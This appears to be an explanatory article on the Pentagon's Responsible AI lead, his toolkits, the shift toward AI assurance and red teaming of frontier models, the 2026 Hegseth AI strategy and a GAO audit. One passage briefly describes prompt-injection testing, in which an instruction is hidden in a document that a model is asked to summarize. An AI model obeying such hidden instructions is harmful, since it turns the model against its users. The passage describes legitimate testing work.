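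## How has the job changed since late 2024, and where is Johnson now?

Johnson's job was expanding in late 2024. On October 29, days after President Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI, Johnson spoke at a CDAO conference on Responsible AI and described work for other federal agencies, the intelligence community and NATO. Within about a year, the administration had changed, the department had moved the CDAO down its hierarchy, and Johnson's official biography described a rather different job.

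### Work for other agencies and NATO

The Chief AI Officer Council, where the AI heads of federal agencies coordinate policy, had four working groups. One was defining "minimum risk practices", the precautions agencies should take with AI that could affect people's rights or safety. John Turner, then the CDAO's acting deputy for policy, said the department was "very pleased that Dr. Johnson was asked to help lead that group", according to DefenseScoop's *How DOD will help agencies comply with the White House's new rules* (2024).

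According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*, Johnson told the conference that the Executive Office of the President had appointed his team to create the recommended process for meeting the risk requirements in Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The team had also added a way for agencies to show that they met the new memorandum. He expected to send them a second version within weeks, after comments from the White House science office and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

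Other agencies might want this because, as Turner told DefenseScoop, developers could already find plenty of tools for detecting bias or checking a dataset but had difficulty combining the results into evidence that an approving official could use.

Johnson also held Staheli's old seat on NATO's Data and AI Review Board, where he co-chaired a sub-group on assessments, toolkits and standards. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office lists both roles in its mid-2025 biography of him, without start dates. By October 2024 his team and NATO had written a version of the Responsible AI Toolkit based on NATO's own principles, but that version is not public.

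Johnson hoped that allies would eventually accept one another's tests. If Britain certifies software that spots incoming drones, for example, the United States may not need to repeat the tests before connecting the two countries' systems, as long as the British process is close enough to the American one. A shared checklist isn't enough for this, because project teams using the American Toolkit set most of their own pass marks. Two countries could answer the same questions and accept very different error rates.

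### The generative AI guidance

At the same conference, Johnson said his division had written the department's generative AI policy. He was probably referring to the *Guidelines & Guardrails* memorandum, which advises the department's components on dealing with the technology's risks early. His mid-2025 biography attributes the guidance to research that his team conducted and oversaw, but does not detail the research.

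CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced a second product, the GenAI Toolkit, on December 11, 2024. The toolkit turns the memorandum into questions for project teams. It has the same structure as the original toolkit, with new or modified questions and 33 more tools.

It also has a prescreening guide, which may be its most useful part, to help teams decide whether generative AI suits a task. For example, a supply officer who wants a chatbot to add up fuel stocks should use an ordinary database instead, because a language model can give a wrong total that sounds confident, while the database will add the numbers correctly. Summarizing long maintenance reports is a better use of generative AI, if someone checks the summaries.

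### From ethical principles to AI assurance

The description of Johnson's job changed between two official biographies. One is from July 2025. The other is undated but uses the name Department of War, so it is from September 2025 or later, probably late that year.

| | Mid-2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson's role | Lead for Responsible AI and the department's main technical adviser on it | Lead for Responsible AI and AI assurance |
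| The division's work | Tools, assessments, governance processes, training and culture that support the AI Ethical Principles | Tools, best practices and policies to "assess and assure" AI |
| Generative and frontier AI | Guidance on generative AI and a version of the Toolkit | Policy on generative AI and red teaming of frontier models |
| Chief AI Officer Council | Co-chair, Risk Management Working Group | Chair, AI Assurance Working Group |
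| NATO | US representative on the review board | No mention |
| Specialties | Autonomy, generative AI, human cognition, human-machine teaming, algorithmic bias, AI ethics | Autonomy, human-agent interaction, red teaming, AI ethics |

The omissions are weak evidence on their own. The later Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office biography is shorter, and the copy on the National Cryptologic Foundation's website may have been written for an audience more interested in security than ethics. Johnson may still have held the NATO seat. The two council groups had almost the same task, helping agencies comply with federal AI risk rules, so they may be one group under two names.

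The new emphasis on assurance was probably real, though, because it also appears in slides that Johnson presented in September 2025. In the slides, Responsible AI means that systems do what they are supposed to do, don't do what they are not supposed to do, and have the trust of the people who use them to fight. The division's work, under the slogans "Build Trust", "Drive Adoption" and "Field First", includes testing AI and finding and reducing policy barriers to it. But Johnson also quoted Hicks about winning because of American values. Neither the slides nor the biographies show what he thought of the change.

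The slides list three difficulties for AI assurance: the technology changes quickly, the department lacks trained staff, and methods for testing alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) are immature. Johnson proposed crowdsourcing, automation and drawing on several disciplines. His division also had an online portal where teams could share tools and documents so others would not have to start from scratch.

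Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave, and frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose AI models. A tester might hide an instruction in a document, ask a model to summarize the document, and check whether the model follows the instruction. Red teaming could make up for the Toolkit's reliance on self-assessment, because a separate red team has no reason to test a system leniently. Neither the slides nor the biography names the models the division tested or gives any results.

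The Toolkit outlasted the change of administration. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for refining the department's toolkits for Responsible AI and generative AI, as R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* notes. The request came under the heading of "secure-by-design" technology, and Johnson's later biography mentions it. The department had not publicly abandoned the principles either. In February 2026 the CDAO still described the Toolkit as a way to check that projects aligned with them.

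### A lower place in the hierarchy and a new strategy

The CDAO lost many senior leaders and technical employees in 2025, as the Trump administration cut the federal workforce. According to budget documents reported by DefenseScoop, the office's chief technology officer post "no longer exists".

In August 2025 the department moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael. CDAO's *Organization* states that the aim was to speed up the department's adoption of AI. By January 2026 the CDAO was one of six innovation organizations that Michael oversaw, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*. The move put one more official between the Responsible AI chief's division and the deputy secretary.

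The head of the CDAO changed as well. Douglas Matty left in December 2025, and his deputy, Andrew Mapes, took over temporarily, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort* (2025) reported. Cameron Stanley had the job by May 2026. This turnover probably made the Responsible AI chief's work harder, since the chief needs the head of the office to issue policy.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out a new AI strategy in a memorandum dated January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Under the heading "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", he barred models with ideological "tuning" and told the department to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He required contracts for AI services to include the phrase "any lawful use" within 180 days. He also gave the CDAO 90 days to write benchmarks for models' objectivity and told it to bring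 all existing AI policy into line with the memorandum.

This gave Responsible AI a different meaning. The AI Ethical Principles restrict what the department does with AI, while Hegseth's version restricts what a supplier can forbid. If a company's terms ban the use of its language model for choosing targets, the principles require the department to ask whether its people can understand the system, use it with appropriate judgment and switch it off. The strategy makes the ban itself a reason not to use the model.

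In theory, the department could buy a model without usage limits and then test it against all five principles. Hegseth neither repealed nor mentioned the principles. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) criticized that omission and warned that commanders might reach different conclusions about how much human control a system needs.

The strategy's deadlines may matter more than its definition. Hegseth argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," and he wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. That leaves a red team at most a month to test them unless the company gives it early access. He also created a board that meets monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. Most of the department's Responsible AI rules are its own policy, so the board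 could probably waive many of them. He ordered metrics for speed, use and effect on missions, but none for safety.

Johnson usually argued that testing builds trust and that trust speeds adoption. Hegseth's strategy does not cover whether operators trust their systems. Bryan Clark, a defense analyst at the Hudson Institute, raised this issue with Air & Space Forces Magazine. He asked how the military would check that an AI system's results were accurate enough to use in decisions, a question Johnson's division existed largely to answer.

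That spring, the new head of the CDAO told a House subcommittee that the department's generative AI platform had more than 1.2 million users and had deployed over 60,000 AI agents. His testimony, *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), did not mention the Responsible AI Division.

In June 2026 Trump replaced the Biden memorandum that Johnson's team had been helping agencies follow, so that part of the team's work was out of date. The new memorandum still requires AI systems to be "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), so AI assurance is still needed. The memorandum also orders an update of Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons. If Johnson's team finished its version of the Toolkit for that directive, someone will have to check it against the new text.

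### The October 2026 audit

GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its report on Responsible AI on October 14, 2026. A Senate committee had asked for it in a report on the fiscal 2025 defense bill. GAO concluded that the CDAO had supported Responsible AI since 2022 but had problems with collaboration and staffing.

Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news summary that quotes the audit, reports that GAO worked on it from September 2024 to October 2026. GAO gathered evidence from officials and surveyed 10 components, including the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, each of which reported on one use of AI. GAO cautioned that the survey results do not generalize to the whole department.

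Hicks's Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components said they had run into collaboration problems in those months that the council could have helped with. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating their work under the Pathway. Air Force officials, who were building their own oversight system, struggled to find out what other components did.

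CDAO officials said that other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit, had got in the way. This is only a partial explanation, because the GenAI Toolkit came out in December 2024, near the start of the gap. Johnson's team was, however, still developing a generative AI version of the Toolkit in mid-2025. The change of administration and the loss of staff may also have mattered, but Bot Mutiny does not report officials giving either as a reason.

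The officials did not blame Johnson or anyone else by name. He led the division for at least part of the gap, but it is unclear whose job it was to call the meetings. The council had no charter setting out roles or how often it should meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

The staffing problem was worse. Oliverio reported that by February 2026 the office had filled only three of its 10 positions. A 2023 memorandum had authorized all 10, including one for an AI ethicist. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others while the office restructured after its move. In April 2026, almost four years after the Pathway's release, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were still incomplete. The vacancies can't explain all of this, because the Pathway assigned many of those tasks to other parts of the department.

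The components had made more progress. Nine of the 10 had set up oversight bodies or taken steps toward them. But according to a Marine Corps response, Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the CDAO lists the Toolkit only for unclassified ones, which is a serious gap for a military toolkit. According to an Air Force response, companies did not reveal enough about the data and algorithms behind their models, which makes it hard to follow the traceable principle. This problem will probably grow as the department buys more commercial models.

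GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations in an email. A charter would be easy to write, but the staffing promise is harder to believe because officials had said they were unlikely to hire. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing, which were still open in May 2026.

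### Johnson's latest known position

The late-2025 biography is the last reliable evidence that Johnson held the post. No public record from 2026 shows whether he still held it. The Responsible AI Division probably still existed in 2026, because GAO listed it among the offices with a significant role. The reports that three positions were filled do not name the people who filled them.

Conference speaker pages can't confirm Johnson's current job, because organizers often don't update them. In July 2026 the Potomac Officers Club, which runs events for government contractors, still listed him as acting chief, a title at least a year out of date. An undated University of Pennsylvania page lists him as chief.

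CDAO's *Leadership* page listed nine people in September 2026, and Johnson was not among them. This is weak evidence that he had left, since the page covers the head of the office, deputies, program directors and the chief of staff, and he may have been too junior to be listed. One of the nine, David Jin, had previously led a separate CDAO division for AI assessment and assurance. Johnson's later title, which added AI assurance, may mean he took over some of Jin's work, or only that their jobs overlapped.

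The department announced in November 2026 that the CDAO, where Johnson may still work, had become the Department of War Super Intelligence Office, following Trump's order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". In the announcement, carried in Soldier Systems Daily's *Archive for the ‘AI / ML’ Category* (2026), the department promised that existing programs would continue but did not mention Responsible AI.
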